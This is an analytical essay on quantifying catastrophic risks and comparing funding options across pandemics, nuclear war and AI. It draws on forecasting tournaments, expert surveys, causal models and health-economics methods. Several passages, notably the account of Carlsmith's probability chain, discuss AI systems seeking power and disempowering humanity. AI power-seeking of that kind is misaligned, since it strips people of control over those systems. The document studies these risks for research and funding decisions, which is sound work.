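The curve is based on limited historical data. Six influenza pandemics since the 1700s each killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's people, which would have been 2 to 6 million deaths in 2017. The 1918 pandemic killed at least 1.1%. That minimum assumes 20 million deaths worldwide, 14 million of them in India. India had only 18% of the world's population, so the true toll was probably much higher. According to one model made for insurers, the chance of another pandemic on that scale is 0.5% to 1% a year. For worse pandemics, Fan, Jamison and Summers had to fit their curve to modelled data.

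They estimate about 720,000 expected deaths a year and an annual loss worth about $500 billion, or 0.6% of world income. Only 28,000 of those deaths are in high-income countries. This average can be compared with the annual deaths from an ordinary disease, although most years have no pandemic deaths and a very bad one has tens of millions.

Most of the expected loss comes from rare, severe pandemics, because of the shape of the curve:

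r(s) = [1 + m(1 − f)s] to the power −[1 + 1/(1 − f)]

Here m sets the scale and f sets how fat the tail is. The estimate of f = −2 gives an exponent of −4/3, so for large s the curve is close to a power law, in which multiplying the severity by a fixed number divides the probability by a fixed number. A pandemic ten times as deadly is about 22 times as rare (10 to the power 4/3), so each tenfold step in severity adds nearly half as many expected deaths as the previous step. On a thin-tailed curve, such as the one for human height, the extremes would add almost nothing.

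Fan, Jamison and Summers also cite an estimate that a 1918-type influenza would have killed 21 to 33 million people in 2015 and would return every 100 to 200 years. COVID-19 began two years after they published, and the Independent Panel's figure of 28 million excess deaths falls inside that range. One event is a weak test, and COVID-19 is not influenza, but few forecasts of rare disasters have been tested even that much. The curve covers only natural influenza, and because it has no upper limit, it gives a small probability to pandemics that would kill more people than are alive.

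### Great-power war: a short record

Analysts can fit the same sort of curve to wars, which also have recorded dates and death tolls. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset fitted one to 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Battle deaths in the larger wars followed a power law with a far fatter tail than the influenza curve, so a war ten times as deadly was only about 3.4 times as rare. Each tenfold increase in deaths therefore adds about three times as many expected deaths as the last, and the total depends almost entirely on the largest war the analyst thinks possible. Noy and Uher (2022), in *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, quote the economist Martin Weitzman on "a race being run in the extreme tail" between falling probabilities and rising damage. Probabilities fall faster than damage rises on the influenza curve, but more slowly on Clauset's.

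How often such wars start is also uncertain. The simplest estimate is one per century, based on two world wars in two centuries, with none since 1945. If wars start at random at that rate, the chance of an 81-year gap is 44%. At two per century it is still 20%. The long peace since 1945 may reflect deterrence, trade or better diplomacy, but luck alone could also have produced it. Clauset calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statisticians could distinguish it from chance.

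The number of world wars is debatable. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and several great powers fought one another in the nineteenth century without starting a world war. The Second World War grew partly out of the First, so they may not be two independent events. Nuclear weapons have also changed how much damage such a war would do to both sides. Projecting one world war per century forward gives a 52% chance of another by 2100, while assuming deterrence has cut that rate to a tenth gives 7%. The historical record is not enough to determine which rate is right.

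Forecasters have more evidence when they look at a single crisis. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) collects forecasts made during the war in Ukraine. In one from October 2022, the forecasting group Swift Centre gave a 2% chance that a NATO country would intervene with ground troops within six months. Turning such a number into a probability for the century would require a forecast of how many crises there will be.

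### Nuclear war: near misses and annual estimates

When an event has not happened in n years, statisticians often use 3/n as the highest annual rate that fits the record (at 95% confidence). States have not fought a nuclear war in the 81 years since 1945, so that limit is 3.7% a year, which would make a nuclear war by 2100 almost certain. The record is therefore consistent with nearly any probability that people seriously propose.

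Some analysts also use near misses as evidence of the risk of nuclear war. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) reports that on 5 October 1960 the American early-warning system indicated with 99.9% certainty that the country was under attack, because a radar in Greenland had picked up its own echo from the Moon. In November 1979 an operator connected a tape of simulated attack data to the same system by mistake. The paper counts 1,152 false alarms of nuclear attack between 1977 and 1984. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a war, the risk from false alarms alone was about 0.14% a year. If the chance was one in a million, the risk was 0.014% a year. Nobody has the data to choose between these two probabilities.

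Near misses also support opposite conclusions. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) argues that nuclear war is most likely to start by accident, and that it might already have happened without Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov. Arkhipov was a Soviet naval officer who opposed firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis, and Petrov was a duty officer who judged in 1983 that a satellite warning was false. A less worried analyst can reply that someone or something has stopped every alarm so far from leading to nuclear war, as the system's designers intended. Even the number of near misses is uncertain, because some incidents are probably still secret.

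Published estimates mostly come from asking experts and forecasters. In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a group of forecasters put the risk of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%, which they thought similar to the annual risk during the Cold War. If the risk stayed at 0.35% every year, the total risk by 2100 would be about 23%. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* similarly calculates that by 2100, a 0.04% annual risk of any use of nuclear weapons adds up to 1 in 33, and a 1% annual risk makes use more likely than not.

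In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts) for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The experts gave 5% and the superforecasters 1%, according to the organisers' summary, *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk*. Spread evenly over 21 years, the annual risks are about 0.24% and 0.05%. Respondents thought tension between NATO and Russia was the most likely trigger.

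Narrower questions can divide even good forecasters. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that in March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. The highest estimate was four million times the lowest. Later events rarely settle such disagreements. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* reports that forecasts of imminent nuclear war in the autumn of 2022 ran from 1.6% to 17%. A year without nuclear war was likely under either forecast, so it did little to show which was more accurate.

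### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to put the risks on one scale is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some of them specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they first forecast alone, then discussed their answers, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts. The organisers then merged groups of superforecasters with groups of experts and asked everyone to forecast again. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

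The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so for distant questions they paid participants for predicting what the other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring, and gave prizes for persuasive written arguments.

The table gives the median forecasts from three summaries of the results: Hadshar's on AI, Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* on pandemics, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* on nuclear weapons. A catastrophe here kills more than 10% of people within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 survive. The last column gives the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates from *The Precipice* (2020), which cover the period to 2120 and are for existential catastrophe, a broader category than extinction.

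| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100: superforecasters | Catastrophe by 2100: experts in the field | Extinction by 2100: superforecasters | Extinction by 2100: experts in the field | Existential catastrophe by 2120: Ord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
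| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% | 17% |

Ord doesn't list great-power war separately because he treats it as something that raises the other risks. AI is the most likely cause of extinction in every column. For catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, superforecasters rank nuclear weapons as the most likely cause, while the experts rank AI first.

The two groups' estimates for nuclear weapons differed by only a factor of two for catastrophe, but by more than a factor of seven for extinction. The institute suggests that the groups disagreed less about the chance of war than about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. No one has tested the climate models, and some participants noted that much of the research comes from people who have campaigned for arms control.

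The medians for engineered pathogens come from very few people. The organisers feared that discussing those questions would produce dangerous ideas, so they kept them out of the main tournament and asked them in a separate survey, which only seven biology experts completed at the end. The hundredfold gap between experts and superforecasters on extinction still greatly affects cost-effectiveness. In Millett and Snyder-Beattie's formula for extinction from biological weapons, counting only people now alive, the experts' 1% gives a cost of about $6,700 per life-year and the superforecasters' 0.01% gives about $670,000.

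The forecasts for natural pandemics are not very consistent with each other. Superforecasters gave a 3.63% chance of a natural pathogen killing over 1% of people and a 1% chance of one killing over 10%, which makes the deadlier event less than four times as rare. The influenza curve would make it about 22 times as rare. Few people can judge intuitively how one very small probability should compare with another.

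The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe is nearly six times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction caused by AI is eight times as high. Part of the gap could come from different views about when powerful AI will arrive. A survey after the tournament asked people to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, so the experts' median was still six times as high. The groups also disagreed about how AI could kill everyone. Sceptics argued that this would be logistically difficult because millions of people live in remote places and would defend themselves. Others replied that an AI system might need to succeed only once.

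*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side persuaded the other much in four months of argument. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to look for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The concerned group put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

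Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that funds much of the work on these risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts were also more likely to drop out (51% against 19%). Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower risk estimates. This might count in the sceptics' favour, but superforecasters know one another, and their advantage was in predicting other superforecasters' answers.

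By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and experts gave 24.6%.

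Over all 38 questions the groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a simple rule predicting no change. The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between a person's short-run accuracy and their estimate of any risk for 2100. Funders therefore cannot use track records to choose between the estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

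### AI: surveys and the Delphi study

Surveys are cheaper than tournaments, and many of the probabilities people quote for AI come from them, including the median estimate of 5% from machine learning researchers. The answers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a survey of the public run alongside the tournament, people who gave the risk of extinction as odds (1 in so many) gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than people who gave percentages. A member of the institute's staff thought the effect would be smaller for experts and superforecasters, but how much smaller is unknown.

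The most detailed recent survey is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. It covered 24 risks from AI, from privacy loss to weapons, and each expert rated only those in their own field. For each risk, the expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the five years to 2030.

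The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments do nothing new about AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The description was deliberately short, so experts may have imagined different policies.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
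| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (unsafe racing between developers) | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With mitigations, only five did, but all 24 still had a chance above 5%.

These numbers are far higher than the tournament's, in which experts gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. Much of the difference comes from how catastrophe is defined. Saeri et al. count harm as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on the scale of a worldwide collapse of democracy. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths. The thresholds in Saeri et al. are also inconsistent with one another. At the American value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, a loss of $100 billion equals about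 7,000 deaths, roughly 140 times fewer than the threshold for deaths. Someone who put 20% on catastrophic harm from cyberattacks may have been thinking mainly of financial losses.

Saeri and his co-authors warn against reading the 18 figures as a high chance that at least one catastrophe will happen. The categories overlap, and the outcomes are probably correlated. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The figures therefore can't simply be added, which would give at least 180%, or combined as independent risks, which would give at least 85%. The authors also caution that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do.

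### Causal models of AI risk

Engineers estimate the probability of a disaster by breaking it into steps. A fault tree starts from the disaster, such as a damaged reactor core, and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. If the core melts only when the main pump and the backup both fail, and each fails independently in one year out of 100, the probability of a meltdown is 1 in 10,000 per year. An event tree starts from a fault, such as a power cut, and works forwards, branching on whether each safety system works. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study of this kind in 1975.

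The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a similar chain for AI. According to Hadshar, he gave a 65% chance that people will be able to build AI systems capable of strategic planning by 2070, 80% that there will be strong incentives to deploy them, 40% that safe ones will be much harder to build than superficially attractive unsafe ones, and 65% that some will then seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion in damage. Multiplying these gives about a 14% chance of such damage, and Carlsmith's figure for an existential catastrophe is 5%. Raising every step by ten percentage points would change the 14% to 25%, and lowering every step by ten would change it to 6%. Splitting the estimate into steps makes disagreements easier to locate, but each probability is still a judgement.

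*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to explain why fault trees and event trees do not yet work for advanced AI. Reactor engineers can list most of the ways a plant fails, but general-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings, can make errors that do not look like errors, and reach their outputs by processes that nobody can fully inspect. A failure that nobody has thought of is missing from the tree, so the estimate of total risk is too low by an unknown amount. The European Union's code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" methods of risk modelling, but the paper finds no consensus on what those are.

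One method adapts the engineering approach and reports bands of risk instead of single probabilities. Bands may be more honest, but a funder comparing two programmes needs to know how much each lowers the probability of a catastrophe. That reduction may be only a basis point (0.01 percentage points), which a wide band would hide.

More specific estimates exist for one narrow route to harm, in which AI helps people cause an epidemic. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the effect of AI helping people with a science degree make a virus as complex as influenza. If AI raised the share who could do so by ten percentage points and also helped them plan an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report equates this rise with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths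 per epidemic. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, biology experts estimated a similar rise, from 0.3% to 1.5%, in the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths if AI reaches certain test scores.

Analysts can check some links in such a model by experiment. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares 77 people's forecasts with the results of a randomised trial of AI help in laboratory work. For the AI-assisted group, the median forecast was 27% and the result was 5%. Superforecasters came closer than the biology experts, though experts have been better at forecasting AI benchmarks. The trial used AI models from mid-2025, so a newer model could give a different result.

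### AI against pandemics, with two sets of probabilities

Suppose a funder can pay for one programme, against either pandemics or AI catastrophe, and either programme would reduce its risk by the same fraction. The better choice is then the programme against the risk with more expected deaths. For pandemics, the funder can use Fan and colleagues' influenza curve, which implies 720,000 expected deaths a year.

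The funder can convert the tournament's AI forecasts into expected deaths, as *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* does. The superforecasters' 2.13% chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity to AI comes to 22 million expected deaths by 2100, or about 280,000 a year, which makes pandemics the better choice by a factor of 2.6. The AI experts' 12% chance gives about 1.6 million deaths a year, which makes AI the better choice by a factor of 2.2.

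Both AI figures are minimums, because they assume that every AI catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity. If extinction counts as the death of everyone, the superforecasters' probabilities imply about 740,000 deaths a year, nearly the same as the estimate from the influenza curve, and the experts' imply about 5.2 million. The pandemic figure is also too low, because it leaves out engineered viruses. A funder who trusts the AI experts would choose AI safety whichever of these estimates they used, while one who trusts the superforecasters would find the choice close or would favour pandemics.

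The tournament's participants did not divide money in proportion to probability either. When asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on these risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first when asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of the risks. Hadshar explains that they thought AI was underfunded at the margin, even though they would give nuclear risk more money overall.

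## What the money buys when there are no outcome data

The comparison above assumed that a programme against pandemics would remove the same fraction of the risk as a programme against AI. Funders have almost no evidence for that assumption, or for any other assumption about how much a programme would achieve. Health systems get this fraction from experiments on patients.

In a randomised trial with enough patients, the group that gets the new treatment and the group that gets the old one or a placebo are alike in everything else, so a large difference in results must come from the treatment. Researchers often report the effect as a relative risk, which is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the other group. Analysts then calculate

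events prevented = people treated × risk without treatment × (1 − relative risk)

If 1,000 people each have a 10% chance of a stroke over the next ten years, a drug with a relative risk of 0.73 prevents 27 strokes. In a group with a 1% chance, it prevents about 3. Relative risks tend to carry over between groups of patients better than absolute numbers do, so analysts usually take the relative risk from trials and the risk without treatment from local records.

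The same formula would work for a catastrophe. Forecasts give a rough figure for the risk without the programme, but there is no relative risk to go with it. Researchers estimate relative risk in a trial by comparing the number of events in each group. For an 80% chance of detecting a treatment that cuts a risk by a fifth, they need about 630 events in the two groups together. Stroke researchers get that many by following tens of thousands of people for several years. Nuclear wars are far too rare for a trial to detect a similar effect from a treaty.

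### Surrogate endpoints

When the outcome that matters is rare or takes years to appear, medical researchers often measure a substitute, called a surrogate endpoint. For example, they may measure blood pressure instead of strokes, or tumour size instead of survival. This can save years, but it works only if treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the final outcome. Researchers check this with trials that measure both.

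Blood pressure has been validated as a surrogate for strokes and deaths. Ettehad and colleagues pooled 123 trials with more than 600,000 participants in 2016 and found that each 10 mmHg reduction in systolic pressure lowered strokes by 27% and deaths from all causes by 13%. Regulators will approve a new blood pressure drug because it lowers blood pressure, without waiting for data on strokes.

Extra heartbeats proved to be an unreliable substitute for deaths in judging heart drugs. People who have many of them after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, to 755 patients and a placebo to 743, after checking that the drugs suppressed the extra beats in these patients. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died,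 against 26 on the placebo, which is more than double the death rate.

A good surrogate must therefore predict the outcome, and changing the surrogate must also change the outcome. Only trials can establish the second condition.

### Two antibiotics bought by subscription

Health systems sometimes have to go ahead without such trials. In 2022 NICE valued two antibiotics, cefiderocol and ceftazidime–avibactam, for infections that resist most other drugs. Doctors keep such drugs in reserve to slow the spread of resistance, so companies sell few doses and have little reason to develop them. The NHS therefore agreed to pay a fixed fee however much of each drug its hospitals used, and needed an estimate of the drugs' value in QALYs. NICE called itself the first organisation of its kind to try to estimate the full value of an antimicrobial.

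Randomised trials of cefiderocol were little help. Two of the three included only patients whose infections still responded to a standard class of antibiotics, and the third included very few with the relevant kind of resistance (NICE, *Cefiderocol for treating severe drug-resistant gram-negative bacterial infections*, 2022). Woods, Kearns and Schmitt, who worked on the evaluation, add in *Assessing the value of new antimicrobials* (2025) that randomising the patients with most to gain would probably be unethical, because doctors would have to give some of them drugs they expected to fail.

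As a surrogate for outcome data, the analysts used laboratory tests that measure how much of a drug it takes to stop bacteria from a patient's sample growing. To estimate deaths and days in hospital from the results, they used two published studies and the judgement of five to seven experts. The committee accepted this as reasonable because nothing better was available.

For cefiderocol, the estimated gain was only 0.02 to 0.15 QALYs per patient, because most of these infections still respond to some older, more toxic drug and the patients tend to be old and already ill. With the committee's preferred assumptions about the number of patients, the model gave 5,400 QALYs over 20 years. The committee doubled this because it thought at least twice as many people could benefit, then increased the result by half to account for benefits the model had missed.

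5,400 × 2 × 1.5 = 16,200 QALYs

Two thirds of the final figure therefore came from the committee's judgement. At the £20,000 per QALY that the evaluation used for opportunity cost, the adjustments were worth £216 million. The committee also raised the estimate for ceftazidime–avibactam from 3,700 to 8,800 QALYs.

The table shows how the cefiderocol evaluation treated each kind of benefit.

| Benefit | Meaning | Treatment in the evaluation |
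|---|---|---|
| Direct | Better health for treated patients, and savings in hospital care | Modelled, using the laboratory surrogate |
| Spectrum | Less use of drugs that kill many kinds of bacteria | None expected |
| Transmission | Fewer infections passed to other people | Left out, because the direction was unclear |
| Enablement | Operations and cancer treatment that can go ahead | Partly modelled, the rest left to judgement |
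| Diversity | Less reliance on any single drug | Left to judgement |
| Insurance | A working drug in reserve if resistance spreads widely | Explored in a rough scenario, then left to judgement |

The effect on transmission was unclear because a drug that cures patients sooner shortens their hospital stay, while one that keeps very ill patients alive may lengthen it and give the bacteria more time to spread.

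Insurance is the benefit most like preparing for a catastrophe. A specialist on the committee suggested a 1% chance that a highly resistant germ would emerge after ten years. It would infect 25 patients in the first year and 20% more each year after that. On those guesses, there would be about 650 patients over the following decade, or 6.5 after multiplying by 1%. Even if the drug gave each of them ten QALYs, the total would be 65, about 1% of the modelled benefit. The committee thought the NHS should be willing to pay more than this kind of average would justify to avoid an untreatable epidemic, but it had no basis for saying how much more.

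Woods and colleagues argue that the committee may have counted some benefits twice, because the model already included some of the benefits that the committee's adjustments were meant to cover. NICE has since replaced QALY estimates for new antibiotics with a points system. Woods and colleagues reply that the evidence is just as uncertain under a points system, and would prefer a simple model that uses expert estimates.

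### Substitutes for a trial

Analysts who study catastrophes also use judgement, but they have much less data to combine it with. Their simplest method is to assume a percentage. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that $250 billion would remove 1% of the risk of extinction from biological weapons, and Matheny assumed that a defence system would stop half of dangerous asteroids. Such assumptions can show whether a programme would be worthwhile if it worked that well, but they don't help a funder choose between risks. If the funder assumes the same percentage for every risk, the ranking depends only on how likely and how deadly each one is. If the percentages differ, the ranking depends on differences that have no evidence behind them.

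Funders can also measure intermediate outputs, such as research papers, trained specialists, or the number of days it takes to detect an outbreak. For some of these, they can test whether their money has an effect. An AI safety fellowship, for example, could compare applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one, and see who was doing useful research five years later. Each year's intake is small, so the fellowship would have to combine several years of applicants. Even a clear result would show only the effect on careers, and the funder would still need to estimate how much those careers reduce the risk of catastrophe.

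Measuring outputs also raises the problem of shared credit. If five organisations were all essential to a treaty and each claims the whole effect, the treaty is counted five times. One solution is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each participant with the average of what it adds over every order in which the participants could have joined. Here, each organisation would get a fifth of the credit. The calculation requires knowing what would have happened without each participant, which nobody knows in practice. Copying another funder's choices avoids this work, but it adds no evidence, and the other funder may be copying too.

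Experts can estimate the effects of programmes that have no measurable output. Asking them about a whole field may work better than asking about one project, because it is easier to picture all AI safety research removing a tenth of the risk than one doctoral student removing a hundred-thousandth. Experts can still be badly wrong about effect sizes, as forecasters were about the trial of AI help in laboratory work. Those forecasters could learn from the trial's result, but forecasts about preventing extinction can't be checked in this way. The people who know a programme best also often run it, which could bias their estimates.

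Causal chains split the judgement into steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives chains for six kinds of AI catastrophe. The one for biological weapons runs from an AI model with dangerous biological knowledge, through the release of a pathogen, to mass deaths. The chains are meant to show where a safeguard could break the sequence, and they don't include probabilities.

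Carlsmith's chain for AI does have probabilities. The first four steps lead to $1 trillion in damage. The last two are a 40% chance that the damage would grow into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity and a 95% chance that this would be an existential catastrophe. All six multiply to about 5.1%. If safety research lowered one of them, the chance that safe systems are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones, from 40% to 30%, the product would fall by about 130 basis points, to about 3.9%. The ten-point improvement is still a guess, although a narrower one that specialists can debate. The calculation also assumes that blocking one route leaves the others unchanged, which is doubtful because people who cannot get help from one AI system can switch to another.

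### Resilient foods against AI safety

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) uses most of these substitutes to estimate whether money for research and planning on resilient foods would protect more of humanity's long-term potential than the same money spent on AI safety. Resilient foods are ones that people can produce with little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed, sugar from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. A full-scale nuclear war could put enough smoke into the atmosphere to block sunlight for five to ten years. The world stores about half a year's food, and by one estimate the paper cites, about 90% of the survivors would die.

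The calculation was a Monte Carlo simulation, a method health analysts also use. A computer ran the model 32,000 times, each time drawing a random value for every uncertain input from a plausible range. This gave a spread of results for each option.

Denkenberger and colleagues built two versions of the model. One took its most important inputs from a survey, and the other used the judgement of Anders Sandberg, a co-author. The table gives the average values.

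| Input for resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of research and planning | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years for which the preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Annual chance of full-scale nuclear war between the US and Russia | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Loss of humanity's potential from such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that the programme would prevent | 30% | 20% |
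| Annual chance of a sudden 10% fall in world food output | 3% | 0.9% |
| Loss of humanity's potential from such a fall | 13% | 0.03% |

The probability of nuclear war has some evidence behind it. In the survey version, it comes from a fault tree of false alarms in American warning systems, which the paper adjusted downwards for the 47 years without a nuclear war since 1975. The share of the loss that the programme would prevent, the equivalent of the effect size in a trial, is pure opinion. The survey asked 32 researchers what percentage of the harm $100 million of research and planning would prevent, and 8 replied. Two of the eight were co-authors, and four worked with ALLFED, the charity that promotes resilient foods and ran the survey. The paper notes that this could bias the answers in favour of resilient foods.

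For AI safety, the model estimated the effect of one more researcher. It put the average existential risk from AI at about 5% over a century. It assumed that about 500 people would be working on safety when dangerous systems arrived, and that doubling their work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes. Because early additions count for more, one extra researcher averts about 1.4 times a five-hundredth of that 3%. Each new researcher also attracts others, which multiplies the effect by 2.3. A researcher costs $6 million over a career. Multiplying the averages gives a reduction in existential risk of roughly 18 basis points per billion dollars. The 3% and the 2.3 were judgements too, taken from earlier unpublished work.

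The results strongly favoured resilient foods.

| Money for resilient foods, compared with extra money for AI safety | Survey version: times as cost-effective | Survey version: chance that foods are better | Sandberg's version: times as cost-effective | Sandberg's version: chance that foods are better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar in 2022 | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |
| Average over $100 million | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
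| The last dollar of $100 million | 6 | 84% | 4 | 93% |

The chances given in the abstract are up to two percentage points higher. The result for the next dollar reversed only when Denkenberger and colleagues moved three inputs to their pessimistic ends in the survey version, and five in Sandberg's. They called the result robust within the model, but thought the uncertainty about the model itself was larger than any uncertainty it could measure.

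Much of the advantage comes from how little anyone had spent on resilient foods. The model assumes logarithmic returns, so each doubling of total spending buys the same benefit and the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. Other returns curves are possible, including the economist Charles Jones's. Less than $1 million had been spent on resilient foods, whereas the AI safety dollars were added to an expected $3 billion, equal to the cost of 500 careers at $6 million each. The robustness test varied the inputs for food but not those for AI safety.

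Some of the figures are hard to reconcile with other estimates. In Sandberg's version, nuclear war reduces humanity's potential by an average of 0.035% a year (0.5% × 7%). In the survey version the figure is 0.25%, which adds up to 5% in 20 years, about as much as the model's AI risk over a century. Ord's estimate of existential risk from nuclear war is 0.1% over a century, or about 0.001% a year. Using it in Sandberg's version would divide the results by about 35. The next dollar spent on resilient foods would still be about three times as cost-effective as one spent on AI safety, but spending $100 million would on average be less cost-effective. The gap is partly because the paper also counts lasting damage that falls short of an existential catastrophe.

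The paper's numbers have also gone out of date since 2022, and it isn't obvious which way an update would move the ratio. The paper put spending on AI safety at about $10 million a year, and Redwood Research's $36 million grant is more than three times that. The model assumes logarithmic returns, so more spending on AI safety makes resilient foods look better. Faster AI progress has the opposite effect. The paper, whose example of increasingly general AI was GPT-3, noted that artificial general intelligence would end the usefulness of food research, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better technology. If a funder expects that within five years, the 20 years of benefit in the survey version shrink to five, and the value of the research falls by about three quarters. The case for the first few million dollars is the strongest part of the argument because it still holds after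 most of these changes.

### Pandemics: outcomes from smaller outbreaks and COVID-19

Of the four risks, pandemics have the best evidence about what programmes achieve. In the main trial of Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine, with about 43,000 people, 8 vaccinated people fell ill, compared with 162 who got a placebo, a relative risk of about 0.05. During the Ebola epidemic in Guinea, researchers vaccinated the contacts of patients either at once or three weeks later. Ten days or more after assignment, there were no cases among the people vaccinated at once and 16 in the delayed group.

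Pandemic preparedness money mostly buys capacity in advance, such as surveillance or a factory that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. Here an intermediate output can be roughly converted into deaths averted. Modellers at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in their first year, or more than a million a month. A programme that brought the next vaccine forward by one month might save a million people in a pandemic of the same size. If such pandemics come once a century, that is an average of about 10,000 deaths averted a year. The figure could be well below that, because the first month of a vaccination campaign protects few people.

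General measures of preparedness have a weaker record. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries' readiness for epidemics, ranked the United States first and Britain second, and both had high death rates from COVID-19. A 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates, although countries where people trusted their government and each other had fewer infections. In 2023 Ledesma and colleagues corrected for uncounted deaths and each population's age, and found that countries with higher scores had fewer deaths. A funder who paid for higher scores would be relying on a surrogate whose link to deaths may be real but appears only under some methods of analysis.

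All this evidence comes from natural diseases, so it cannot show whether Millett and Snyder-Beattie were right to assume an effect of only 1% against a virus designed to cause extinction.

### Nuclear risk: disputes over the sign of an effect

Experts disagree about whether spending on some nuclear programmes helps or does harm. The classic case is missile defence, which supporters argue could stop an accidental launch or a small attack. Critics reply that a rival who fears losing the ability to retaliate will build more missiles or plan to fire them sooner. Partly for this reason, the United States and the Soviet Union limited such defences by treaty in 1972, though the United States left the treaty in 2002. Experts also disagree about deep cuts in arsenals. A war with fewer warheads would kill fewer people, but some strategists think a small arsenal would tempt an enemy to strike first.

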